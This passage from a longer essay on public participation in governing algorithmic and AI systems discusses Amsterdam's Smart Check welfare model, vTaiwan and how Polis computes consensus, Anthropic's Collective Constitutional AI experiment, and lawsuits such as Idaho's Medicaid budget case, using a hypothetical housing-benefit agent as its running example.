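Amsterdam tested what a council of affected people can do. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes Smart Check, a model that gave welfare applications a risk score to help find incorrect ones. Smart Check was not an AI agent. The city released several versions of it to journalists, so outsiders know an unusual amount about how it worked.

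When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the first screening. It wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share finding errors, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, staff would still check each flagged application, and another employee would make the final decision.

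The team chose an "explainable boosting machine", a kind of model that shows how each fact changes a score. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The final version used 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies a weakness in the training data, in which more than half of the past cases were labelled worth investigating, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

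#### The council says no

The city consulted its Participation Council, which had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and advocates, and could give advice without being asked. Staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop.

openresearch.amsterdam, a city research site, lists its objections. The council thought that treating facts such as year of birth as signs of fraud was discriminatory. It considered the use of so much personal data disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on people's data without transparency or democratic control.

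Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the group had "too much emotion" ever to agree. But the 3% figure supports the council. Among 1,000 applicants, about 30 would be committing fraud. A model that wrongly flagged one in ten of the other 970 would send 97 of them to investigators to find at most 30 people committing fraud. The city could answer that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt later.

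The team removed age and some other variables, took more care over personal data, and carried on. The council, which had changed the model's inputs but not its purpose, stopped taking part. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project.

#### What counted as fair

In May 2022 the team tested the model on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

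| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share flagged among applicants who did not merit investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three measures, but the model's flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants. If two groups differ in how often their applications merit investigation, making a model fairer by one measure can make it less fair by another. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This choice was reasonable, but it was also a value judgement that a council or an assembly could have made.

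The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. To correct this, the team reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had merited investigation, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and they did the reverse for the other cases. In tests, the gap nearly disappeared. Caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

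Amsterdam's elected councillors learned of the plan only in March 2023, just before the pilot. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt the city was informing them instead of asking for their vote.

#### How the project ended

During the pilot, in spring and summer 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The bias had reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others. Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations had increased, but each was about as likely as before to find a problem. openresearch.amsterdam says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and made fewer false accusations, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account is more persuasive on performance because they published their data and code. But with so few applications, chance could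 explain part of the gap between men and women.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Councillors agreed with his decision in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

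The Participation Council had called for this outcome 20 months earlier, and openresearch.amsterdam describes citizen participation as crucial. The council's advice improved the model. But the project ended because the city could not rule out discrimination, which its own team had accepted from the start as a condition for continuing. If the pilot had shown equal error rates and better accuracy, the city would probably have continued, even though the council's objection about proportionality would still have applied.

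Stopping the model also didn't change how the city treated applicants. The city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city and opposed the project, suggested a different objective when he asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

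Amsterdam abolished its Participation Council on 24 January 2024. The repealing ordinance, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), says an evaluation had found that the council was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. Dutch law requires cities to involve benefit recipients, and a year later Amsterdam created a successor through *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025).

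The new council has six to twelve members, ideally split evenly between benefit recipients and organisations that represent them. The city executive appoints the members and must explicitly consider any advice they submit on time, usually within six weeks. The ordinance doesn't require the executive to publish its reasons for rejecting advice. Former members of the old council cannot join because the city wanted to give other people a turn, but this also excludes people who had spent months learning how to question an algorithm.

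### Letting people's models vote

*WeBuildAI* (2019), by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues in Pittsburgh, gave affected people more direct influence. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity whose volunteers deliver surplus food to organisations such as food pantries. The charity had to decide which organisation got each donation. Choosing the nearest one saved volunteers' time, but sending the food further might help a poorer neighbourhood.

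The researchers asked donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff to compare pairs of possible recipients and say which should get a donation. A computer used the answers to build a model of each person's priorities. People could also write their own scoring rules, and they chose whichever version represented them better. For each new donation, every person's model ranked the possible recipients. The system then combined the rankings with a Borda count, which gives points according to place. With three recipients, first place earns two points, second place one and third place none. The charity's dispatcher saw the recipients with the most points and made the final choice.

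Participants felt that their models represented them, and the combined algorithm distributed food more fairly than the staff had. Most importantly, their priorities became part of the algorithm, so nobody had to persuade a manager to adopt them afterwards. But the charity had invited them to take part, and its staff and volunteers broadly agreed on the goal of feeding people. The four groups also did not include the people who ate the food.

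Such influence is unusual. Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed about 80 research papers and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023). They distinguished between consulting people, including them in design, collaborating with them and letting them own the system. Most projects only consulted people, often about a detail such as the user interface, and left the main decisions to the developers. Smart Check fits this pattern, although its council also tried to answer whether the model should be built at all, which the city had not asked.

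The housing office could copy the Pittsburgh method by asking tenants, caseworkers and taxpayers which of two doubtful claims its agent should examine first. This would work well for a system that only ranks claims. But an agent also decides what to do next, such as how many documents to demand, and it couldn't learn from a ranking when to stop asking for them. Participants would have to judge whole sequences of steps, and somebody would have to check that the agent followed their judgments.

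### One hundred seats

Suppose the minister lets a panel of 100 people decide how much weight the housing agent should give a wrongly stopped payment. If claimants are 3% of the population, a randomly drawn panel will include three on average, and about one panel in 20 will have none. If a panel with three claimants splits into ten discussion groups, at least seven groups will have no claimant to correct the others' assumptions.

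Organisers can oversample claimants, meaning that they choose more of them than their share of the population. Suppose they choose 30 claimants and 70 other people, and the panel votes on whether a wrong stop should count four times as heavily as a successful recovery. If 27 of the claimants and 28 of the others vote in favour, the proposal passes with 55 votes. But if the organisers weight the votes so that claimants count for only 3% of the total, support drops to 41.5% and the proposal fails.

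Weighted and equal votes both let claimants explain what it is like to lose a payment, but only equal votes give them more power. Weighting suits organisers who want the panel to mirror the public, and equal votes suit those who think people with more at stake deserve more say. The organisers need to choose before the vote, because afterwards everyone will know which method favours them.

The panel could instead ask each member to name a weight and adopt the median, the figure in the middle. Three claimants who all named very high figures would hardly move the median, but 30 would move it to the figure named by someone more protective than about 70% of the non-claimants. If that figure were four, the agent's threshold would rise to 0.8.

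Reserved seats for claimants still might not bring in anyone the agent has wronged. If each claim comes from a different person, only 2% of claimants wrongly lose their benefit in a year, so more than half of random groups of 30 claimants would include no such person. The office could invite people who had won appeals, but they are likely to be more confident or to have had a good advocate. It would do better to use its random check of 400 stopped payments. About 160 of those would turn out to have been wrongly stopped, and organisers could draw several members from the people affected.

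A permanent council could go further and have a veto. If it can veto only changes, the current instruction, "maximise recovered overpayments", stays in force whenever the council refuses one. If the agent needs the council's yearly approval to run, the office has to offer tenants an objective they can accept. Taxpayers could fairly object that this lets claimants block checks on their own claims. One compromise would be to suspend only the agent and let caseworkers continue the checks, as Amsterdam did, provided the office also measured how often the caseworkers were wrong.

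## The case for large-scale online consultation: vTaiwan and Polis

A panel of 30 claimants leaves out nearly all of the tenants whose claims the housing agent screens. Supporters of large-scale online consultation would invite all of them. A tenant could spend a few minutes on her phone writing what she thinks the agent should pursue and voting on other people's statements. Software would then look for statements that people accept even though they disagree about much else. The best-known example is vTaiwan, a process for discussing new laws in Taiwan. Its main tool is Polis, an open-source program that groups people by how they vote on each other's statements.

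Polis is attractive partly because thousands of people can take part cheaply. Its designers also aimed to shift control of the agenda from the people who run a conversation to the people who take part in it (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021, *Polis*). The Belgian panel had to answer its organisers' questions about AI, whereas a tenant in a Polis consultation can bring up loans from relatives even if no manager has thought about them.

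### From the Sunflower Movement to Uber

In 2014, students and activists in Taiwan's Sunflower Movement occupied government buildings for more than three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China. According to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018), the government afterwards invited some of the activists to create a platform for communicating with young people, and volunteers from g0v, a community of programmers and activists, built and ran vTaiwan. The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, says on its *vTaiwan* page that a government unit runs the process. The magazine's account is more likely, because Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, told the magazine that g0v volunteers were at the heart of vTaiwan, whereas civil servants ran the government's own petition site, Join.

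*Conversation Networks* (Roy, Lessig and Tang, 2025) describes vTaiwan's stages. People first discuss an issue at weekly meetups, which helps them write good statements. They then vote on statements in Polis. Smaller groups with facilitators turn the points of agreement into practical recommendations, and officials turn those into policy.

The first test, in August 2015, was about Uber, which taxi drivers fiercely opposed. The organisers invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers, and advertised on Facebook to reach a wider public. Small and colleagues report that nearly 2,000 people took part and about 100 of them submitted nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, and the analysis excluded anyone who had voted fewer than seven times, which left 98 statements and 1,238 people.

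Within days the votes showed a group in favour of Uber and another, about twice as large, against it. Members of both groups then began writing statements that the other side might accept. People who opposed Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners, for example, but they didn't dispute that taxi services could improve. Eventually seven statements had almost universal approval. One was a vague call for a fair regulatory regime, but others made specific proposals, such as registering private passenger vehicles and letting drivers join several fleets and platforms.

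Tang took the seven statements into face-to-face talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and the government adopted new regulations along similar lines. This is good evidence that an online consultation can contribute to a national rule, but Roy and colleagues, who include Tang, consider the conversations before and after the vote as vital as Polis itself. Unlike the people Taiwan's government invited to its 2024 assembly, the Polis voters were not a random sample, so their votes can't show what share of the Taiwanese public agreed.

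### The record after Uber

In 2016 vTaiwan took up a problem that the finance ministry had failed to solve. The ministry wanted to legalise online alcohol sales, but merchants, e-commerce platforms and groups worried about children had spent years failing to address each other's concerns. About 450 people joined the consultation in March. Within weeks they had recommended that only a few platforms and distributors sell alcohol, and that customers pay by credit card and collect their purchases from convenience stores, where a child would find it hard to pick up a bottle unnoticed. The government put these suggestions into a bill by late April. Then a new president, Tsai Ing-wen, took office, and her administration withdrew all pending bills, including the alcohol bill, which never became law.

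The government had no duty to follow vTaiwan's results or to explain why it had dropped them. Jason Hsu, a former activist and opposition legislator who had helped to create vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth". The Tsai administration used vTaiwan only for digital issues, reasoning that people who care about those issues are comfortable with online discussion. C.L. Kao, a co-founder of g0v, thought the government should have tried it on pensions and labour law. A benefit office that consulted people this way could miss many of those it most needs to hear from, because they may not be comfortable online.

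vTaiwan's website claimed in August 2018 that it had handled 26 cases and that 80% of them, or about 21, had led to decisive government action. Later accounts are more generous. Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, credit it with contributing to 26 pieces of legislation. The website's figure is the safer one, because at least one consultation produced a bill that failed.

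Hsu later told the Daily Beast that vTaiwan had not been used for any major decision since 2018 and that legislators didn't take it seriously, because the government didn't have to adopt its recommendations. Beth Noveck, who directed the Governance Lab at New York University, had praised vTaiwan in 2018 as far more institutionalised than similar projects elsewhere. In *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, she responded to Hsu that more than 200,000 people had helped to shape legislation through vTaiwan, and that other platforms had disappointed too. Residents of Madrid submitted 28,000 proposals to the city's platform, Decide Madrid, and only one became policy. But Noveck agreed that vTaiwan's early success had not lasted and called its later record disappointing. Her defence covers what vTaiwan did before 2018, so it doesn't answer Hsu's complaint.

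vTaiwan is still in use. In December 2024 it held a consultation with the Taiwan Network Information Center on what Taiwan should consider when regulating AI, to gather ideas for a proposed basic law. Yang and Bachmann report that 104 people voted online, forming five opinion groups, and 44 attended a workshop. Although the subject was important, the online vote drew about a twentieth as many people as the one on Uber. Yang and Bachmann's 2025 totals for participants and laws are also almost the same as those circulating in 2018, which suggests that vTaiwan has done little on a large scale since then.

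### How Polis finds agreement

Suppose the housing office asks the public, "What should our agent try to achieve?" A participant sees one short statement at a time, such as "Keep paying until a caseworker has spoken to the tenant", and can agree, disagree or pass. She can add her own statements of up to 140 characters, but she can't reply to anyone else's. Tang thought the lack of replies removed much of the motive for trolling.

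Polis stores the votes in a table, or matrix, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It records 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Most cells stay empty. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) reports an average of 10.57 votes per person in the Uber consultation, about 5% of the 197 statements submitted. Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement, so if most voters agree with a statement, Polis treats someone who never saw it as mildly in favour.

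The program then simplifies the table, which may have hundreds of columns, using principal components analysis. This method finds the directions along which people's votes differ most, and the program keeps the top two. Each person becomes a dot on a flat map, close to people who voted in similar ways. Because the filled-in averages pull people who voted rarely towards the centre, Polis moves them back out by multiplying their distance from the centre by the square root of C/c, where C is the number of statements and c is the number they voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements is moved twice as far from the centre.

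The map loses a lot of detail. In the Uber consultation, it left out more than 70% of the variation in votes. The first direction, which separated supporters of Uber from opponents, captured 22%, and the second, which mostly reflected attitudes to regulation, captured 6.2%.

Next, Polis clusters the dots with a method called K-means. It places several centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It does this with two, three, four and five groups and favours the number that gives the tightest and best-separated groups.

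Finally, it scores each statement for what Small and colleagues call group-aware consensus. For each group, the program estimates the chance that a member agrees:

(number who agreed + 1) / (number who saw the statement and voted or passed + 2)

The score is the product of these estimates over all the groups. The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate away from certainty when only a few people have voted. If only two members of a group have voted on a statement and both agreed, the estimate is 3/4, and if nobody has voted, it is 1/2.

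Suppose 100 people vote on the two statements below. Polis sorts the voters into a group of 80, mostly taxpayers who have never claimed benefits, and a group of 20, mostly claimants.

| Statement | Agree, group of 80 | Agree, group of 20 | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop payments as soon as the agent suspects an overpayment | 60 | 4 | 64 | 61/82 × 5/22 ≈ 0.17 |
| Keep paying until a caseworker has spoken to the tenant | 48 | 12 | 60 | 49/82 × 13/22 ≈ 0.35 |

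The first statement has more supporters, but the second scores twice as high because a majority of both groups accept it. In an ordinary vote, the 80 could always outvote the 20. Multiplying the estimates gives the smaller group as much influence on the score as the larger one. This is the strongest reason for a tenant to prefer Polis to a poll.

The protection works only if the claimants form a group of their own. If the main disagreement were about whether to trust computers, Polis might instead find two groups of 50, each with 40 taxpayers and 10 claimants. If everyone voted as before, 32 people in each group would agree with the first statement and 30 with the second. The scores would be about 0.40 and 0.36, so the statement in favour of stopping payments on suspicion would rank higher. Polis has no record of who claims benefits. The office could find out by including a statement such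 as "I have claimed housing benefit", but Polis would not build its groups around the answer.

### What 119 conversations reveal

*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examines how the software and its users shape the results. Gelauff found usable data from 271 Polis conversations and analysed 119 that had at least 100 participants and a clear voting period, with about 6.5 million votes on 43,542 statements in total. The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements, and stayed open for 11 days. The collection depends on what organisers published, and one Slovak organisation ran 22 of the 119 conversations, so it shows the range of practice better than what is typical.

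The median participant in these conversations cast 28 votes in a first session of about four minutes, and only 8.5% of participants are known to have returned for another. The share of statements people voted on depended mostly on how many were available to them. The median participant voted on 93% of the available statements in 48 conversations where the list was short enough to finish, but only 15% in 64 others where the list kept growing.

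This makes it hard to learn what a small group thinks. Suppose 2,000 people join the housing consultation, 60 of them claimants, and together they submit 500 statements. If each person votes on 30 statements and the votes are spread evenly, each statement gets 120 votes, but fewer than four from claimants. The office could recruit 1,000 claimants, or it could limit the list to 40 statements so that nearly everyone votes on nearly all of them. A short list gives better figures, but somebody has to choose the statements.

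That person works for the convener, the body that sets up a consultation and decides its question, participants and rules. Conveners wrote a median of 23 statements before voting opened. In about half of the conversations, a moderator had to approve a participant's statement before others could see it. Across the conversations that Gelauff could classify, moderators rejected about 45% of participants' statements. The rate was much lower in the median conversation, at 14% where the list was short and 30% where it was open-ended. Polis doesn't show participants whether a moderator has accepted their statement, so a tenant who wrote "Scrap the agent" might never learn that nobody else had seen it.

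Moderators don't seem to have used this power mainly to silence dissent. Gelauff compared statements that moderators removed after at least ten votes with other statements from the same conversation. People agreed with the removed statements less often, but mostly because they passed more often, not because they disagreed more. One would expect this if many of the removed statements were confusing or off-topic. Small and colleagues nevertheless acknowledge that Polis relies on benevolent moderators. A benefit office that moderates complaints about its own agent has a conflict of interest.

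The software also chooses which statements to show. For most of the time since 2018, its designers have intended it to favour statements that are new, that separate the groups or that people agree with. Gelauff calculated that if two otherwise similar statements have ten votes each, all agreeing with one and all disagreeing with the other, Polis gives the popular one 121 times the weight when it picks what to show next. If the first ten people to vote on "Scrap the agent" are taxpayers who all disagree with it, claimants who arrive later will seldom see it, even if most of them would have agreed. A bug switched off this weighting between March 2025 and July 2026, so participants then saw a different mix of statements from the one the designers intended.

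Outsiders can't fully check the groups either. Polis updates its map as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous map. The final groups therefore depend on the order of events, but conveners can export only the last state. Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups. When he recalculated the number of groups from the final votes, his result matched Polis's in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33 and lower in nine. He doesn't claim that his numbers are more correct. But since a statement's score depends on the groups, a different starting point could change which statements appear to have everyone's support. Gelauff advises conveners to run their own analysis once voting has closed. If the housing office published the votes, a tenants' union could do the same and dispute the office's reading.

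### Feeling represented and reaching agreement

In *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* (2024), Naveen Venkat, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested whether people recognise their own concerns in a Polis summary. The randomised controlled trial used a nationally representative sample and compared Polis's summary with two alternatives. One drew on argumentation theory and aimed to avoid contradictions within each perspective. The other drew on social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into a joint decision. Participants consistently felt that the social-choice summary represented their concerns better than Polis's did.

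Polis first finds groups and then looks for statements that describe or unite them. A social-choice method can instead start by checking whom a list of statements leaves out. Typically, if a summary has room for ten statements and a tenth of the participants all support the same idea, the summary must include something that at least one of them supports. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* points out that Polis offers no such formal guarantee. For a small group of claimants, this guarantee could matter more than a high consensus score, because it would put their complaint in front of the minister even if most people disagreed with it. However, Venkat's trial measured how people felt about a summary, not whether officials acted on it.

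Other critics doubt that Polis produces agreement. Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, argues that Polis's developers have redefined consensus as a pattern that a computer finds in votes, when it used to mean something people reached by talking. Connor calls the results "illusions of consensus". Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association near Amsterdam, told Connor that his group gave up on Polis after one experiment, in which the software identified consensus among statements that the group could see no connection between.

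This is one association's experience, and Connor otherwise relies mainly on media coverage and the developers' public statements. But it fits the Uber case, where people still had to meet to turn seven popular statements into a regulation. Even if 90% of participants agree that the housing agent should be "fair" and 90% that it should be "efficient", they still haven't agreed on what it should do when a claim looks doubtful.

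Revel and Pénigaud would use such tools to help a public understand itself, but warn against making their output binding. They argue that there is no single public will for an algorithm to measure, because every method builds in its own idea of what counts as representative. In Polis, a statement is representative if people who otherwise disagree endorse it. That is a good reason not to turn Polis scores directly into law, but if the scores are only advice from tenants, the office is free to ignore them, as Taiwan's government was.

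### Writing public input into a model

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that used the results of a Polis vote directly to train an AI model. Anthropic ran it with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology. They used Constitutional AI, a training method in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. A model compares possible answers against a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and training then makes it more likely to give the answers that fit better.

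The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, excluding people unfamiliar with generative AI. They started the conversation with 21 statements of their own. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. In total, they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Moderators cut the list to 275 by removing statements that were duplicates, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too unclear. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because a chatbot had no means of reporting anything. A government agent with access to email and official databases might well be able to report it, so the same statement would be one of the most important for the public to discuss.

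Polis found two opinion groups. The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus and kept the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They chose that number partly because they thought training was more likely to work if the two constitutions were similar in length. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723. A statement that both groups supported equally would have needed about 85% of each group to agree. One that 95% of one group and 70% of the other agreed with would have scored about 0.67 and been excluded. The researchers then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions to the model.

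About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, including for people with disabilities. More of its principles described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

The researchers tested whether this made a difference by training one model on each constitution and keeping everything else the same. The two models performed almost identically in language and mathematics, and people who talked to both found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. It was also more likely to answer controversial questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists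 accept that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

Public input therefore changed how a model behaved. However, the researchers could not directly measure how well the model followed its principles. They also gave every principle equal weight, which left the model to balance any that conflicted. They recognised that people would need to think much more about such trade-offs.

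*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI but notes that it involved a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues chose the consensus score to prevent majority rule by giving each opinion group a say, and it partly succeeded. A large majority in one group could not impose a principle on the other, but a minority spread across both groups had no such protection. A principle that mattered only to a few people needed the approval of nearly everyone else. The principle on disability, for example, passed because people without disabilities supported it too.

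Anthropic and its partner decided who took part, which statements to keep, where to set the cut-off and how to word the principles. The public constitution didn't replace the company's own, though Anthropic later added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that the company consulted outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy for its current constitution. The participants had no right to have their principles adopted or to be told why most of them were not.

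Even a constitution written entirely by the public would not settle what a government agent pursues. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers the company's general-access models and notes that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so a government would have to ask which principles apply to the model it buys. The housing office also adds its own instructions. It could tell a model trained to be honest, impartial and easy to understand to maximise recovered overpayments, and the model might then write clear letters telling tenants that they are losing their benefit.

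### Asking the public for a number

The housing office could hold a consultation about its own instructions instead. It most needs to know how heavily to count a wrongly stopped payment against a successful recovery, and Polis is poorly suited to that. Small and colleagues say it doesn't work well for ranking or prioritising options. If people agree both that the office should recover every overpayment and that it should never stop a rightful payment, Polis will report both as points of consensus without showing how people would weigh one against the other.

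The office could avoid this problem by writing the trade-off into the statements. One might read, "Wrongly stopping £100 of rent is at least as bad as failing to recover £100", and others might use "twice as bad" or "four times as bad". The votes would show which ratios each group accepts. Suppose nearly everyone accepts the first statement, while most claimants but few taxpayers accept "four times". The consensus score would favour the first, which implies that the agent should stop a payment only when the probability of an overpayment is above 0.5, rather than the 0.8 that claimants wanted.

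That would still protect them much better than the present instruction, which gives no weight to a wrong stop. But a method that rewards what every group can accept tends to settle near the position of the group that wants the least change. Claimants who think 0.5 is too low would have to argue for more in the talks that follow, as the taxi drivers did with Uber, and the office would have to agree to hold those talks.

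## The case for lawsuits, campaigns and refusal

A government office can refuse to hold talks with tenants, so supporters of lawsuits and campaigns prefer pressure that the office doesn't control, such as a court order, a newspaper investigation or a protest outside the ministry. Many of them also distrust invitations to help design a system, because a government that has consulted its critics can present the result as partly their work.

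### Conflict and consent

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe gave this distrust a philosophical basis. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argued against Habermas that reasoned discussion can't remove political conflict, because people want incompatible things and some have more power than others. In her view, every agreement leaves somebody's demands out, and calling it a consensus makes those demands look unreasonable. She proposed what she called agonism, in which democracies turn enemies, who try to destroy each other, into adversaries, who fight hard but accept each other's right to fight.

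If a consultation about the housing agent settled on a threshold of 0.5, Mouffe would ask who loses under that figure and whether they can reopen the argument. Her theory is less helpful on how they could win it. Open conflict tends to favour groups with the most money and members, and benefit claimants are usually short of both.

The sociologist Mona Sloane and three colleagues made a related criticism of AI projects in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They distinguished participation as work, such as labelling data, often without pay or recognition; participation as consultation, in which designers ask for people's views; and participation as justice, in which people share power over a long period. "Participation-washing" means using the language of participation to make a project look fairer than it is. For example, if tenants tested the agent's letters,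 they would be doing free quality control, and the office could announce that tenants had helped to design the agent.

People can refuse to give their approval. Amsterdam's Participation Council did so when it stopped taking part in Smart Check, but the city carried on without it. Refusal works better when an institution needs something from the people who refuse, or when somebody else can force the institution to stop.

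### What happened in 43 disputes

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, examined how institutions respond to such pressure. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", and got 296 results. They also drew on news coverage and two earlier studies. They chose from 87 candidates, selecting cases in which identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable institution and taken action to press them. They stopped at 43, when new cases added nothing to their categories. The cases involve companies as well as governments, and the government systems are mostly formulas, risk models and facial recognition, not AI agents.

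Research has found four kinds of challenger. Affected individuals usually act after a concrete loss. Public-interest groups support them, or take up harms that are small for each person but affect many people. Unions and professional groups sometimes act before anyone has been harmed. Regulators join in when they lack the power to force a change themselves. Disputes often begin with one bad decision and widen to include the system's design or the institution's conduct.

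Institutions mostly resisted. For each of the six responses Pi and colleagues identified, the table gives an example and a version the housing office might use.

| Response | Example from the study | The housing office's version |
|---|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Workday, which sells hiring software, argued that employers made the hiring decisions | "A contractor wrote the scoring rule" |
| Deny or play down the harm | Arkansas officials stressed that some disabled people had gained hours of care | "Most of the stopped payments were correct" |
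| Restrict the ways to complain | Arkansas argued that people had to finish its internal appeals before suing | "Each tenant must appeal separately" |
| Defend the algorithm | Boris Johnson, then the UK's prime minister, called an exam-grading system "robust" | "The agent is more consistent than our caseworkers" |
| Withhold information | Idaho called its formula for care budgets a trade secret | "Publishing the instructions would help fraudsters" |
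| Concede a little, or delay | Amazon kept monitoring its French warehouse workers while appealing against a fine | "We have repaid the tenants who sued" |

The study sorts outcomes into four levels: individuals get their money back, the institution repairs or abandons the system, a law or wider practice changes, or little or nothing changes. The third outcome occurred after five years of pressure over German police data. A dispute can produce several of these outcomes in any order. For example, the chatbot company Character.AI restricted minors' access before any of the families suing it had won.

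Five factors affected the result. Challengers did better when they could show a concrete harm and trace it to somebody's decision, and when they had allies and publicity. They also did better when the institution had a cheap alternative to the system, and when a court or regulator could enforce a change. Framing mattered too, because separate complaints are easier to dismiss than evidence of a pattern. Pi and colleagues found that strength in one factor doesn't make up for the lack of another. For example, Google employees helped end the company's part in Project Maven, a US military project, but later protests against Project Nimbus, which supplies cloud services to the Israeli government, failed because the contract prevents Google from withdrawing.

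Of the 43 cases Pi and colleagues list, 16 involved the abandonment of a system, 15 a legal or institutional reform and five a technical repair. These figures are not success rates, because the researchers relied on public sources, which favour dramatic disputes, and started partly from research on institutions that had dropped algorithms. Such a study would miss a tenant who gives up after the first letter.

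### Idaho's secret formula

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for care that lets about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities live in their own homes or in the community instead of institutions. In 2011 the state cut many of their yearly budgets after introducing a new software tool. According to the complaint in the resulting lawsuit, quoted by Courthouse News, some people lost as much as 42% of their budget without an explanation.

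The tool applied a fixed formula. An assessor ticked boxes on a form, and the software started from a set sum and adjusted it for each answer. For one woman it began with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation. Anyone could have checked this with a calculator, but the state refused to disclose the formula. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, officials called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets".

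The ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties organisation, filed the case in January 2012. Because its lawyers couldn't examine the formula, they argued that the state had violated due process by cutting people's support without giving them a real chance to object. The court halted the cuts for the people who had sued and ordered the state to disclose how it calculated their budgets. In 2014 it extended this protection to all 3,600 people in the programme, on whose behalf 16 people had brought the case. The ACLU of Idaho expected the extension to restore about $16 million in support (*Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*, 2014).

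Once the lawyers could see the formula, they could challenge its quality. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the state built the tool. The state started with 3,512 past records, but so many were faulty that the software could use only 733. One record gave a participant a budget of $24 million. The state expected the tool to set inadequate budgets for up to 15% of participants, but had never checked how many received them. Until the state abolished human review of the budgets, reviewers had raised 62% of those they looked at. Judge Lynn Winmill ruled that such an unreliable tool violated due process.

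In a settlement that the court approved in January 2017, the state agreed to build a replacement, with a goal of finishing in two years. It chose a commercial assessment after a working group that included the ACLU's lawyers compared three candidates. But the publisher refused to let participants see the user manual. In 2023 the court ruled that keeping the manual secret would be unconstitutional, and the publisher stopped working with Idaho, so the state had to start again.

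The two sides disagree about who caused the delay. According to an account given to the Idaho Legislature (2026), the state was close to introducing the new system in 2022 when the plaintiffs' lawyers raised new concerns. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) accepts that nobody had foreseen the problem with the manual and that the state had made serious efforts. But it finds the state in contempt because officials postponed the launch on their own and missed a June 2022 deadline without asking the court for more time.

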